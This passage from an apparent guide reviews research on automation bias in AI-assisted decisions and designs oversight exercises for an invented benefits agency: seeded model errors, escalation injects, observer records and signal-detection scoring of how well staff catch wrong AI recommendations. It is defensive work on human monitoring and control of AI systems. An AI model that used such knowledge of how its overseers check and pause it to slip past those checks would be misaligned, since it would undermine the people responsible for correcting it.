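Trained professionals might be harder to mislead than students on a simulated spacecraft, who have no professional knowledge to rely on. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a twenty-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

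Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three reviewers then scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which version.

The physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The flawed set also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent). If the main score weights all six cases equally and both groups did about equally well on the three sound ones, the group with the flawed set lost an average of nearly 30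 points on each case with an error.

The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every physician had taken it. Physicians without the course might have done much worse. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect how much the sound recommendations helped the other half. The trial does show that physicians were vulnerable to wrong advice they were free to ignore, even after twenty hours of teaching that included lessons on critical evaluation.

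Dratsch and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in an experiment with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, includes both experiments and reports that accuracy in reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. It describes the evidence of harm as coming from single studies or studies with limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Still, the findings on these physicians and on the experts in Parasuraman and Manzey's review make it hard to argue that job experience is enough protection.

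Qazi and colleagues then tried changing what physicians saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians received a *nudge*, a cue meant to influence a choice without restricting it. They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers had calculated the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

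The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This trial and the earlier one compared different things and used different versions of ChatGPT, so we shouldn't conclude that the nudge recovers half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

It also isn't clear how the physicians used the traffic light. It may have made them look harder at doubtful cases. Or they may have shifted their trust from one AI output to another, which would work unless all three models made the same mistake and the light turned green. If the benefits agency adds such a light to its screens, its decision lab should include a few wrong matches that show a green light.

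### Learning to distrust good advice

Practice could also make people too distrustful. A caseworker who has accepted several wrong recommendations in exercises might start rejecting correct ones, which would leave the agency paying people who aren't eligible. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 spacecraft experiment counted how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so their results can't rule this out.

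In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked at how seeing errors affects people's willingness to use an AI tool. They had 577 American adults watch a tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, depending on the group. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

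People relied less on a tool that made more errors, but the difference was surprisingly small. Someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times out of ten should be willing to pay up to 45 cents for a chance at 50 cents, and someone who expects it to succeed half the time should pay up to 25. Participants who saw the worst tool bid close to 25 cents, while those who saw the best one bid far too little. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's.

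Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for organisers who worry that one absurd seeded error will ruin caseworkers' trust in the model. The number of errors seems to matter more. In a lab where four of forty recommendations are wrong, caseworkers may conclude that the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 2 per cent, someone should tell them afterwards.

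All of this concerns willingness to use a tool, which is different from checking it. An ideal caseworker would keep using a model that is right 98 per cent of the time and still open the case file to check its recommendations. The agency can see whether practice helps people do both by counting the correct recommendations they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

### Practising the call to someone senior

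Caseworkers also need to practise phoning the duty manager. Some of the most relevant research on such calls comes from surgery, where junior doctors have to decide when to call a senior colleague about a patient who is getting worse. None of the studies below involved advice from an AI system.

Arora, Hull and colleagues (2015), in *Crisis management on surgical wards*, put 185 residents (doctors in specialist training) from five hospitals through two simulated scenarios in which a patient deteriorated after an operation. The residents had a debrief after the first scenario, and their clinical performance and teamwork were better in the second.

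This is a large group for this kind of research, and it is encouraging that a single debrief might help. But the study compared the residents only with themselves. By the second scenario, they knew that a patient in this simulation was likely to deteriorate, and people might do better the second time even without a debrief. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it ran the two-postcode scenario in March and a three-postcode scenario in April. To learn anything from the second session, the agency should change the type of fault and include a session in which nothing is wrong.

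Individual feedback seems particularly important for phone calls. *Descriptive feedback with targeted education to improve telephonic escalation of care*, an Australian simulation study, describes junior doctors who normally attend a group orientation and then receive sporadic training at work. Nobody gives them individual feedback before they start treating patients, and hospitals have no system for identifying poor performers early. A tabletop exercise for eight caseworkers has a similar weakness, because one confident speaker can explain how to report a cluster while the other seven just agree. If each caseworker has to phone a busy, slightly impatient duty manager, the organisers will soon see which of them can explain the problem in thirty seconds.

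Practice can't remove every obstacle to calling for help. In *Escalation of care in surgery* (2015), a systematic risk assessment, surgical staff and experts identified 18 hazardous failures in the process of getting help for a patient, only three of which were adequately controlled. The assessment attributed the other 15 to outdated communication technology, understaffing and barriers created by hierarchy. Training might make a junior doctor more willing to phone a consultant, but it won't replace outdated equipment or add staff.

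Johnston, Arora and colleagues tried to improve several of these conditions together at a UK hospital. Senior surgeons began visiting the ward twice a day, and a chief resident was always available there. Staff also received an escalation protocol and cards with the team's contact details. Comparing a ward before and after so many changes can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of having a senior colleague nearby, though I expect the colleague matters more.

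 The agency might likewise get more calls from moving the duty manager's desk next to the caseworkers than from another hour of training.

### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

The researchers tested nearly all these effects soon after creating them. In the 2010 spacecraft experiment, the benefit of one early failure lasted through the two-hour session, but nobody checked whether it lasted a month. Ordinary work with a reliable system may well wear it away. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study that measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4 per cent before AI came into routine use and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other things may also have changed, but the drop fits the worry that people lose the skill of checking when a machine does most of it for them.

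It is also uncertain how far the results apply to managers. The participants were mostly students and physicians who judged one case at a time and could be given another a few minutes later. A chief executive decides whether to halt a model perhaps once in several years, on incomplete evidence and with a minister waiting for an explanation. None of these experiments asked anyone to stop a system on which other people depended. Experiencing a failure in an exercise might plausibly make her act sooner than reading about one would, but that is an extrapolation from engineering students.

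The agency can gather better evidence about its own caseworkers. If it has forty, it could draw lots to choose twenty to practise in a decision lab in spring, and the other twenty would practise in autumn. In summer, all forty would work through the same prepared cases, containing four planted errors in total, so each group would have 80 chances to miss an error. If practice reduced misses as much as one early failure did on the simulated spacecraft, and the effect lasted until summer, the unpractised group would miss about 16 errors and the practised group about four. A result of 16 against 12 could easily be due to chance, particularly if two or three careless people accounted for most of the misses, so the agency would need to repeat the comparison before spending more on training.

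## Writing the scenario and scripting the AI system

To compare practised and unpractised caseworkers, the agency needs cases with known right answers. An exercise for managers needs such cases too, along with a story that makes them use their authority. It is safer to start with a decision than with the story. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) found that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics they found interesting instead of gaps in the participants' skills.

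### From a decision to a set of injects

The writer begins by choosing one decision and one authority that is in doubt. The invented benefits agency picks the decision to keep acting on the day's recommendations. Under its draft decision-rights map, only the director of operations may end a hold on the suspensions, and he has no deputy for this. The agency wants to know what its staff would do if he could not be reached. One doubtful authority is enough for a session, because a group given three would probably settle the easiest and run out of time for the others.

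Next comes the *ground truth*, a private account of what is really happening in the scenario. A template published by the state of Oregon, the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, gives it to everyone who runs or assesses the exercise, so that they share one understanding of events. The agency's version reads as follows:

- At 2 a.m., the supplier's overnight update restored a two-year-old address file. A housing association has since renumbered its flats in two postcodes, so the model confuses tenants with their neighbours.
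- Sixty of the day's 1,200 recommendations come from those postcodes, and 48 of the sixty are wrong.
- The old file lacks a housing estate finished last year, so the model recommends nobody who lives there.
- Everywhere else the model is working normally. It has also found a real fraud, in which fourteen claims from one address pay into the same bank account.

Players will ask questions the writer did not expect, such as whether anyone changed the system overnight. If the writer records the ground truth, facilitators running the scenario in different weeks will give the same answer.

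The writer then decides what each role can see. A caseworker has her own files and the reasons the model gives, but not her colleagues' files. The duty manager has the totals and a phone. The IT specialist has a status page that shows no faults and a change log that mentions the address file, but he has to think to open the log. No player should be able to identify the fault alone, but together the players must have access to enough evidence to find it without relying on luck.

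The writer turns to the injects only at this point. FEMA's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), has planners discuss who originates each event, which player receives it, what that player should do and when. A Massachusetts template, the *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, adds the channel, the objective and a space for the actual time beside the expected one. For AI-informed decisions, the list also needs a column for the right or escalation threshold that each inject tests, and the writer can usually cut any inject that has no entry there.

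Some players won't do what the writer expects. Vykopal and colleagues describe exercises that "flow well on paper but freeze in practice" because a team misses an action the designer thought was obvious, so the next event never arrives. FEMA's remedy is a contingency inject, which the facilitator uses only if players need a prompt.

Finally, the writer must define a good response before anyone plays, because a confident group can make almost any decision sound reasonable afterwards. The standard should depend on what the players could know at the time. If the duty manager orders a two-hour hold over a suspicious cluster that turns out to be harmless, she may still have decided well.

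Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, proposes a way to make that reasoning visible. In his tabletop exercise about online manipulation campaigns, participants respond to each inject by listing alternative explanations, separately rating their confidence and the severity of the possible harm, and stating what evidence would change their assessment. Scala has not yet reported results from running the exercise, but the two ratings match the probability of error and the harm in the agency's escalation formula, and they would show whether a duty manager thinks a fault is unlikely or unimportant.

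### Scripting the model's mistakes

The model in the exercise should be right most of the time, as it is in real use. Its error rate should come from the agency's own investigations, because published figures may be only assumptions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review of US food-assistance payments, assumes that 80 per cent of the AI's flags correspond to real errors. It varies how many errors the AI detects and how many the reviewers correct, but keeps the 80 per cent fixed, although that figure matters most to a caseworker deciding whether to believe a flag.

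A realistic error rate makes the exercise slow. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a caseworker would have to review 200 files to see four errors on average, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes a file. With forty files, almost half the caseworkers would see no errors. Organisers can accept a higher rate in a short session or spread the seeded errors over months of ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) mentions two precedents for the slower approach. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners check, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside those of real patients. The agency could add invented claimants to the daily queue, so that a missed error never stops a real person's payment.

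Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test staff with deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report how many the staff override. They warn that such tests probably overstate how often staff catch flaws in real work. A caseworker could also score perfectly on such a test by rejecting every proposal. The script therefore needs some correct outputs that look wrong, so that she has to check before deciding.

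The script also needs cases in which the AI system misses something, since people seem to learn to catch the kind of failure they have experienced. Omissions may be the more common kind of failure in some uses. According to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI-written clinical summaries contained invented content in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. Caseworkers can't catch omissions if they see only the people the system has flagged, so the exercise must also give them files it didn't flag.

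The agency uses this schedule for a decision lab with forty files, ten of them unflagged. In the 33 files not in the table, the model's output is correct and appears correct.

| File | The model's output | The truth, and where it appears | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Suspend a woman whose landlord vouches for her | Right: a bank statement shows a second income | Checking before rejecting |
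| 14 | Suspend a man because of his father's records | Wrong: the dates of birth differ | Commission error |
| 20 | No alarm | Wrong: a letter says the claimant has moved abroad | Omission error |
| 26 | Suspend two claimants who share a phone number | Right: both claims carry the same signature | Trusting the model again after it has failed |
| 31 | No alarm | Wrong: a payslip shows a wage above the limit | Omission error late in the session |
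| 36 | Suspend a tenant, with 97 per cent confidence | Wrong: the tenancy agreement shows that the partner with the income lives next door | Commission error despite high confidence |
| 38 | Suspend the tenant's neighbour | Right: his bank statement shows rent from a lodger | Judging each case on its own evidence |

Caseworkers who sit together should get the files in different orders, but each order should have one error of each kind in the last quarter. Before the lab, an experienced colleague should try to find each error from the file alone. If she can't find one, a caseworker's failure to catch it wouldn't be evidence of automation bias.

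The silent errors need this check most. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better than those systems, but a missing fact is understandably harder to spot than a wrong one.

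### Scripted, replayed or live output

| Source of the AI output | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted by the organisers | Depends on the writer, and errors can look planted | The same for every group | Low, since the claimants are invented |
| Replayed from past work | High, with real wording and real mistakes | The same for every group, until staff recognise the cases | Exposes personal data, and the recorded "right" answer may be wrong |
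| Live model | High, especially if players can ask it questions | Poor, since groups may see different outputs | The planned error may not appear and an unplanned one may |

An archive of past outputs is also limited because it contains only the errors somebody found. People who lose a payment by mistake complain, but those who keep receiving one by mistake seldom do, so the archive will include few silent failures.

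The agency should script the AI system's outputs and base the wrong ones on real mistakes, with the claimants' details changed. It then knows every right answer and can give the same test to forty people. A live model makes more sense when the decision comes out of a conversation, such as when a manager questions an AI assistant before signing a contract. Organisers should still use a copy that can't send letters or change payments, and keep a record of everything it produces.

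### A 90-minute script for the benefits agency

The players in this invented scenario are two caseworkers, the duty manager and an IT specialist. The director waits in another room, and the others can phone him until he stops answering. The facilitator plays everyone else. The scenario runs in real time from 10.30 a.m. to noon, when the suspensions that caseworkers accept that morning take effect. The scenario takes all ninety minutes, so the debrief needs extra time afterwards.

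| Minute | Inject | Decision forced | Right or threshold tested | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The caseworkers' daily count shows 34 people in one postcode and 26 in the next. Two in each is usual. | Keep working, or phone the duty manager? | Threshold of ten people in a postcode | A caseworker phones, and the duty manager acknowledges within ten minutes |
| 14 | A claimant's file contains a tenancy agreement that contradicts the model. | Reject one suspension, or report a possible shared fault too? | Caseworker's right to overrule; threshold for conflicting evidence | She does both |
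| 24 | The supplier emails the duty manager that all systems are normal and average confidence is 97 per cent. | Accept the reassurance, or hold all suspensions? | Duty manager's right to pause; thirty-minute limit | She orders a hold, or gives a specific reason to wait and decides within the limit |
| 35 | A colleague has checked five files from the whole list, picked at random. All were right. | End the hold, or look further? | Director's sole right to restart | The hold stays while someone checks files from the two postcodes |
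| 46 | The model recommends suspending fourteen people at one address elsewhere in the city. | Reject them as more of the same, or check? | Caseworker's right to accept | She finds the shared bank account and accepts the recommendations |
| 56 | A table of recommendations by area arrives without comment. A new estate that usually has about fifteen has none. | Ignore the zero, or investigate it? | None: the agency has no threshold for missing recommendations | Someone asks IT to explain the zero |
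| 66 | The supplier phones to say that it has replaced an old address file and the agency can resume. | Resume, or ask for proof? Who tells the regulator? | Evidence for a restart; 24-hour limit for notifying outsiders | The hold stays, and the duty manager phones the regulator or sets a time to do so |
| 76 | The fraud team wants the suspensions outside the two postcodes to go ahead at noon. The director's office says he is on a plane until four. | Restart without him, or keep everything on hold? | Right to restart, which has no deputy | The hold stays, or the group asks the chief executive to name someone who may decide |

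The supplier's email is accurate. Its servers are running normally and the model is confident, but neither fact shows that the addresses are right. The later phone call is also accurate, but it can still mislead participants. The model made today's list before the supplier replaced the file, so someone has to run the list again.

The five correct files are also evidence, but weak evidence. Checking five files at random works well for a fault that affects 60 per cent of the list. This fault affects 48 of the 1,200 recommendations, or 4 per cent, so a random check of five files would miss it about four times in five. Checking five files from the two postcodes would almost certainly reveal it.

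Two contingency injects keep the session moving. If nobody has phoned the duty manager by minute 12, another caseworker asks whether anyone else is getting strange cases from that part of town. If the duty manager has not decided within 30 minutes of the report, the IT specialist should hold the suspensions under the agency's default rule. If the specialist forgets the rule, the facilitator announces the hold and notes that both he and the duty manager missed it.

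The last inject is hard to answer because keeping everything on hold delays more than a thousand suspensions that are probably correct, while restarting requires authority that nobody in the room has.

### Language models as role-players

In this script, the facilitator has to play the supplier, the fraud team and the director's office. A language model could play some of those parts. The evidence on how well this works comes from cybersecurity teaching, mostly with university students. None of the projects below trained executives.

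In *EduSOC*, Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built a simulated security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Students receive a stream of genuine and false alerts and work out which to escalate. The session lasts ninety minutes, including a briefing and a debrief. Students can question five colleagues played by a language model, each with a limited area of knowledge. For example, the network specialist can discuss unusual traffic but can't confirm who owns an account.

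A conventional program holds the ground truth and generates each colleague's findings, and the language model only turns these into conversation. Its instructions forbid it to reveal whether an alert is genuine or to confirm a student's conclusion. This arrangement makes sense for the benefits agency too, because the supplier could answer unexpected questions without changing what happened to the address file. Higgins and colleagues concede that such instructions can't guarantee consistent behaviour, and some students complained of vague or inconsistent answers.

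They tested 50 students from three courses with the same ten questions before and after the session. The average score rose from 6.5 to 7.4, but nearly all the gain came from 19 postgraduates in information security. The 11 management undergraduates gained less than a tenth of a point, yet their confidence in their own abilities rose the most of any group, which is worrying for an agency whose managers aren't specialists. There was no comparison group, so even the postgraduates' gain may partly come from seeing the questions twice.

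*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) is a browser game that puts a language model on the player's side. It adapts a card game in which players uncover the hidden stages of a cyberattack. One person plays with AI teammates, which are instructed to wait, then ask questions, then give clues. They are told to reveal the full solution only when the player has met the objectives or the session ends. A separate assistant gives hints on request. The hints may help a beginner learn, but in a test of human oversight they would make it hard to tell the player's judgement from the assistant's.

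Only four graduate students tried the game, and all four got full marks on a three-question quiz taken only afterwards. On a five-point scale, they rated their likelihood of using the AI version at 4.25 and the cards at 2.25. None of them had the cards during the study, though, and the survey asked them to imagine preparing for a job interview within days, while describing the card game as one for groups with a human facilitator. Their preference is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence about learning.

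The INJECT platform has had much more practical use, but it has no language-model role-players. Vykopal and colleagues used it for 25 exercises with 743 participants between October 2024 and March 2026. The software sends injects at set times or when a team reaches a milestone, such as blocking a particular address on a simulated firewall. When a scenario needs an outside party to answer emails, instructors do it with the help of prepared replies. Vykopal and colleagues found AI tools useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice, producing variants of an inject and finding gaps in the milestones, but designers still had to judge what an exercise should achieve and how hard it should be. These lessons come from participants' feedback and discussions among eight instructors, who did not compare the platform with paper exercises.

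The agency can start with INJECT's approach and write a dozen replies for the supplier in advance. If it later uses a language model, the facilitator should read each message before the players do. The model should not stand in for the director. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave language models the same briefings and options as human participants in crisis simulations, reports that systematic comparisons between the two are scarce. Also, a simulated director's agreement to a deputy would not give any real person the authority to restart.

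### Faults that a trial run reveals

A script needs a trial run with people who haven't seen it. Under FEMA's doctrine, planners normally don't take part in the exercise itself, and they would also be poor subjects for a trial because they know about the address file. Staff from another office are a better choice, since testing the script on them won't spoil the scenario for the intended participants.

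A common fault is to make one party obviously to blame. If the supplier sounds evasive or the model is wrong in every inject, the trial group will want to stop everything within minutes and nobody will argue for carrying on. The writer can fix this by giving each party a respectable reason for its actions. The supplier's email is more persuasive because it is true, and the fraud at the single address gives the players a reason to keep using the model.

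A scenario with a single right answer makes players look to the facilitator for approval or ask what they are supposed to do. Observers may find that a sensible decision doesn't fit anything on their sheet. INJECT's designers check whether an unexpected route is a valid solution or a weakness in the scenario, and the agency should do the same. For example, if the trial group suggests releasing only the suspensions outside the two postcodes, the writer should decide before the real session who would have to approve that and what evidence would justify it.

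Technical detail can also take up time meant for the decision. The signs are that the IT specialist does most of the talking, or that the group spends fifteen minutes on how the model matches addresses and two on whether to hold the suspensions. The writer can put the technical explanation on a two-sentence card for the IT specialist to read out. The tenancy agreement has to stay in the file, though, because the caseworker needs it to recognise the error.

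## Running the session and scoring the decisions

A scenario that worked well in its trial run can still go wrong in the actual session. If the chief executive opens the discussion by saying that the supplier has always been reliable, the caseworkers will probably agree, and the observers will record a consensus that the remark may have created.

CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) says facilitators should keep to time limits and control strong personalities without dominating the conversation, but doesn't explain how. The techniques below rest mostly on common sense, since few experiments have compared ways of running these sessions.

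### Choices for the facilitator

At the two or three injects that matter most, participants should write down their own decisions before anyone speaks. A card with space for the choice, a confidence rating and one line of reasoning takes about a minute to fill in. Suppose the supplier's reassuring email arrives at the invented benefits agency, and three of the four players write "hold the suspensions" while the duty manager writes "wait". After ten minutes of discussion, all four say they would wait. Without the cards, the organisers would not know that three players had first chosen to hold and then given in.

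Writing also makes people stop and think, which a caseworker with two minutes per file rarely does, so a group that fills in a card at every inject will look more careful than it is at work. In a decision lab, the caseworker's click already records her choice, so she doesn't need a card.

The most senior person should speak last, so that her opinion doesn't silence junior staff. She can ask questions while she waits, although one like "Are we sure this isn't just a busy morning?" would reveal her opinion. When the agency tests whether staff can hold all suspensions within thirty minutes, people should speak in whatever order they normally would, because managers don't wait their turn in real incidents. The rule is more useful in sessions that look for gaps, where the organisers want to hear what the caseworkers know.

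Participants should dial the numbers on their real contact lists, because someone who says "I'd phone the night deputy" may have the previous deputy's number. Callers should begin with "this is an exercise", and the organisers should warn the people on the lists that a call may come, without saying when. Otherwise an IT specialist might think the call is real and stop real payments.

A visible clock keeps the group aware that further discussion uses up its time. When the limit in the decision-rights map runs out, the facilitator applies the default and moves on, even if the group is about to decide. Organisers who want to measure whether a group can meet a limit should run that limit in real time. Some shorten the limits to fit more into a session, but a group that decides in five minutes when the real limit is thirty hasn't shown that it would meet the real one.

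The agency's script makes the director unreachable near the end, and the facilitator can also remove someone who is already in the room. Once the duty manager has ordered a hold, the facilitator hands her a card saying that she has been called away, and she leaves the table without saying anything more. This tests whether her deputy knows why she ordered the hold, which files she wanted checked and whom she had promised to phone back, whereas her absence from the start would test only whether she had a deputy. She can sit with the observers and note each thing the deputy has to guess. The facilitator should wait to remove her until she has made the decisions the organisers want to assess.

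Facilitators find it hardest to judge when to intervene. NASEMSO's *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook*, written for emergency medical services, allows facilitators to prompt players to keep the exercise going, while CISA tells evaluators not to prompt at all and to pass players' questions to the facilitator. The facilitator should step in if a page is missing from a file, if colleagues start attacking one person, or if someone is about to phone a real claimant, but not because of a wrong decision or a long silence. Observers should record every prompt, because if a caseworker voices a doubt after the facilitator asks "Does anything strike you about the addresses?", the doubt came partly from the facilitator.

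He also has to decide when to reveal the right answers. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions with an AI assistant. The assistant was either right about all of the first four or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident in. Students who had learned the right answer after each conversation gave in to the unreliable assistant 21 per cent of the time and to the reliable one 67 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, students gave in to the unreliable assistant 48 per cent of the time and to the reliable one 38 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

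Feedback can change how people treat a system within a few cases. In a training session, the facilitator should give it after every file. In a session that measures how caseworkers already behave, the facilitator should withhold the answers until the end.

### No blame, but still an explanation

The no-blame rule, which the State of Oregon's *TTX Facilitator Handbook Template* calls a "no-fault environment", is harder to apply in an exercise about responsibility. If nobody has to answer for anything, the group can't practise answering for a decision, and the director may leave thinking the whole team shares a duty that is his alone.

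An exercise can require people to explain a decision without making them bear consequences such as lost pay or promotion. Ten minutes before the end, the facilitator could play a member of parliament whose constituent has lost her payment. The person listed as accountable on the map then has two minutes to explain what the agency decided, who decided it and what they knew at the time, after which the facilitator asks one hard question.

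Managers should face these questions at least as often as caseworkers. If the facilitator asks a caseworker why she missed a date of birth but never asks the director why the caseworker had only two minutes to find it, participants practise blaming the person closest to the error.

Participants may also be more careful if they expect such questions. In the flight simulations described earlier, people who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias. That is a good reason to practise explaining decisions, but the extra care also affects the results, so the organisers should handle the questions the same way in every session they intend to compare.

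The facilitator should say at the start what the observers will record, whether they will use names, and who will read the notes. He shouldn't promise to keep real problems secret. If a caseworker admits that she stopped opening files in March, the agency has to look for claimants who wrongly lost their payments, even if it never records who told it. He also shouldn't call the session no-blame if it is a pass-or-fail test that could affect someone's job.

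### What observers write down

CISA asks evaluators to note who made each decision, what it was, what triggered it, how the group reached it and its outcome. It also warns that people who write at length miss what happens next. For AI-informed decisions, observers can concentrate on five items. The last column gives entries from an invented run of the agency's 90-minute script.

| Item | How to record it | Entry at the invented agency |
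|---|---|---|
| Time from first cue to doubt voiced | Start when a player can see the cue. Stop when someone says or writes that the output may be wrong. | Postcode count appears at minute 5; a caseworker says "that can't be right" at minute 9 |
| Time to a person with authority | Stop when someone who may pause the system answers. Voicemail doesn't count. | First call at minute 10; duty manager answers at minute 19 |
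| Who claimed the decision | Note who said "I have decided". Then have each player privately write down who decided. | Two players name the duty manager, one names IT, one writes "all of us" |
| Reasons written down | Copy them before anyone learns the outcome. | "60 people in two postcodes, normally 4" |
| Whether the pause took effect | Check the copy of the payment system, whatever people announced. | Hold ordered at minute 33; at noon, seven suspensions accepted earlier still go out |

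Timing each step separately helps the organisers find the cause of a delay. This group took 28 minutes to get from the first cue to an order. The caseworkers noticed the problem quickly but took nine minutes to reach the duty manager, who then took 14 minutes to decide. More training in spotting clusters would not help this group much, but a second phone number might save several minutes.

The reasons have to be written down before the outcome is known, because people remember their reasoning differently afterwards. A duty manager who ordered a hold because she disliked the supplier may sincerely recall an hour later that she was worried about the address file.

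The seven suspensions are the most serious entry. Everyone in the room believed that the hold had worked, and in a discussion-only exercise they would not have learned that it hadn't.

### Scoring by signal detection

Observers can use *signal detection theory* to score how well a group tells good recommendations from bad ones. The theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the habit of favouring one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

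Suppose a group at the agency works through 40 recommended suspensions, including 8 that the organisers deliberately made wrong. The group overrules 5 of the 8 wrong recommendations and 4 of the 32 correct ones.

| | Overruled | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 8 |
| Correct recommendations | 4 (false alarms) | 28 (correct acceptances) | 32 |

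The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the group overruled, 5 / 8 = 0.625. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct ones that it overruled, 4 / 32 = 0.125.

Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate is much use alone. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) asked 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners recognised 77 per cent of the matching pairs and the novices 70 per cent, which makes the novices look almost as good. But the novices declared a match for 52 per cent of the pairs that didn't match, compared with 12 per cent for the examiners.

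To combine the two rates, imagine that each recommendation causes the group some amount of doubt. Correct recommendations cause less doubt on average and wrong ones more, but the amounts vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is zero for 0.5, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones, and most spreadsheets calculate it with NORM.S.INV. For this group:

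d′ = z(0.625) − z(0.125) = 0.32 − (−1.15) = 1.47

A group that couldn't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones would score zero. The same formula gives about 1.9 for the fingerprint examiners' pooled answers and about 0.5 for the novices'. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but these figures give some idea of the scale.

The *criterion*, written c, describes how much doubt the group needs before it overrules:

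c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.32 − 1.15) = 0.42

A c of zero would mean that the group draws its line halfway between the two peaks. A positive c means that it needs more doubt than that, so this group leans towards accepting the model's recommendations. Reports should state what counts as a hit, because the sign of c depends on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts taking good advice as a hit, so a leaning towards acceptance gives a negative c there.

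Accuracy, the simpler measure, does not show any of this. The group made the right choice for 33 of the 40 files, or 82.5 per cent, but someone who clicked "accept" on every file without reading anything would have scored 80 per cent.

Accuracy can also stay the same while people's standards change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling the sets apart, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. If the agency redesigns its caseworkers' screens, it should check c before and after, even if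 accuracy hasn't changed.

### Choosing where to draw the line

Leaning towards acceptance is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a second group overrules 6 of the 8 wrong recommendations and 7 of the 32 correct ones. Its d′ is 1.45, practically the same as the first group's, so it is no better at recognising errors. Its c is only 0.05 because it overrules more readily.

In the session, the second group prevents one more wrong suspension, worth 4,000 euros by the agency's estimate, and wrongly rejects three more correct ones. This is worthwhile if each wrongful rejection costs less than about 1,330 euros. The same level of suspicion could be far too high in real work, where the model might be wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the second group would catch 2.5 more errors and wrongly reject 92 more correct suspensions, so a wrongful rejection would have to cost less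 than about 109 euros for this to be worthwhile.

People may adjust to how common errors are without noticing. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, the share of fakes affected how readily participants called a card fake, but had no measurable effect on how well they told fakes from genuine cards. Robson and colleagues cite similar work in which people missed more of what they were looking for when it was rare. Caseworkers who catch 5 of 8 errors in a session where a fifth of the recommendations are wrong may well catch a smaller share at their desks if errors are rarer there.

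The agency's model is wrong in 8 of the 40 cases, which is a compromise. Robson and colleagues recommend equal numbers of right and wrong cases for the steadiest estimates, but caseworkers would not believe for long that the model was wrong half the time.

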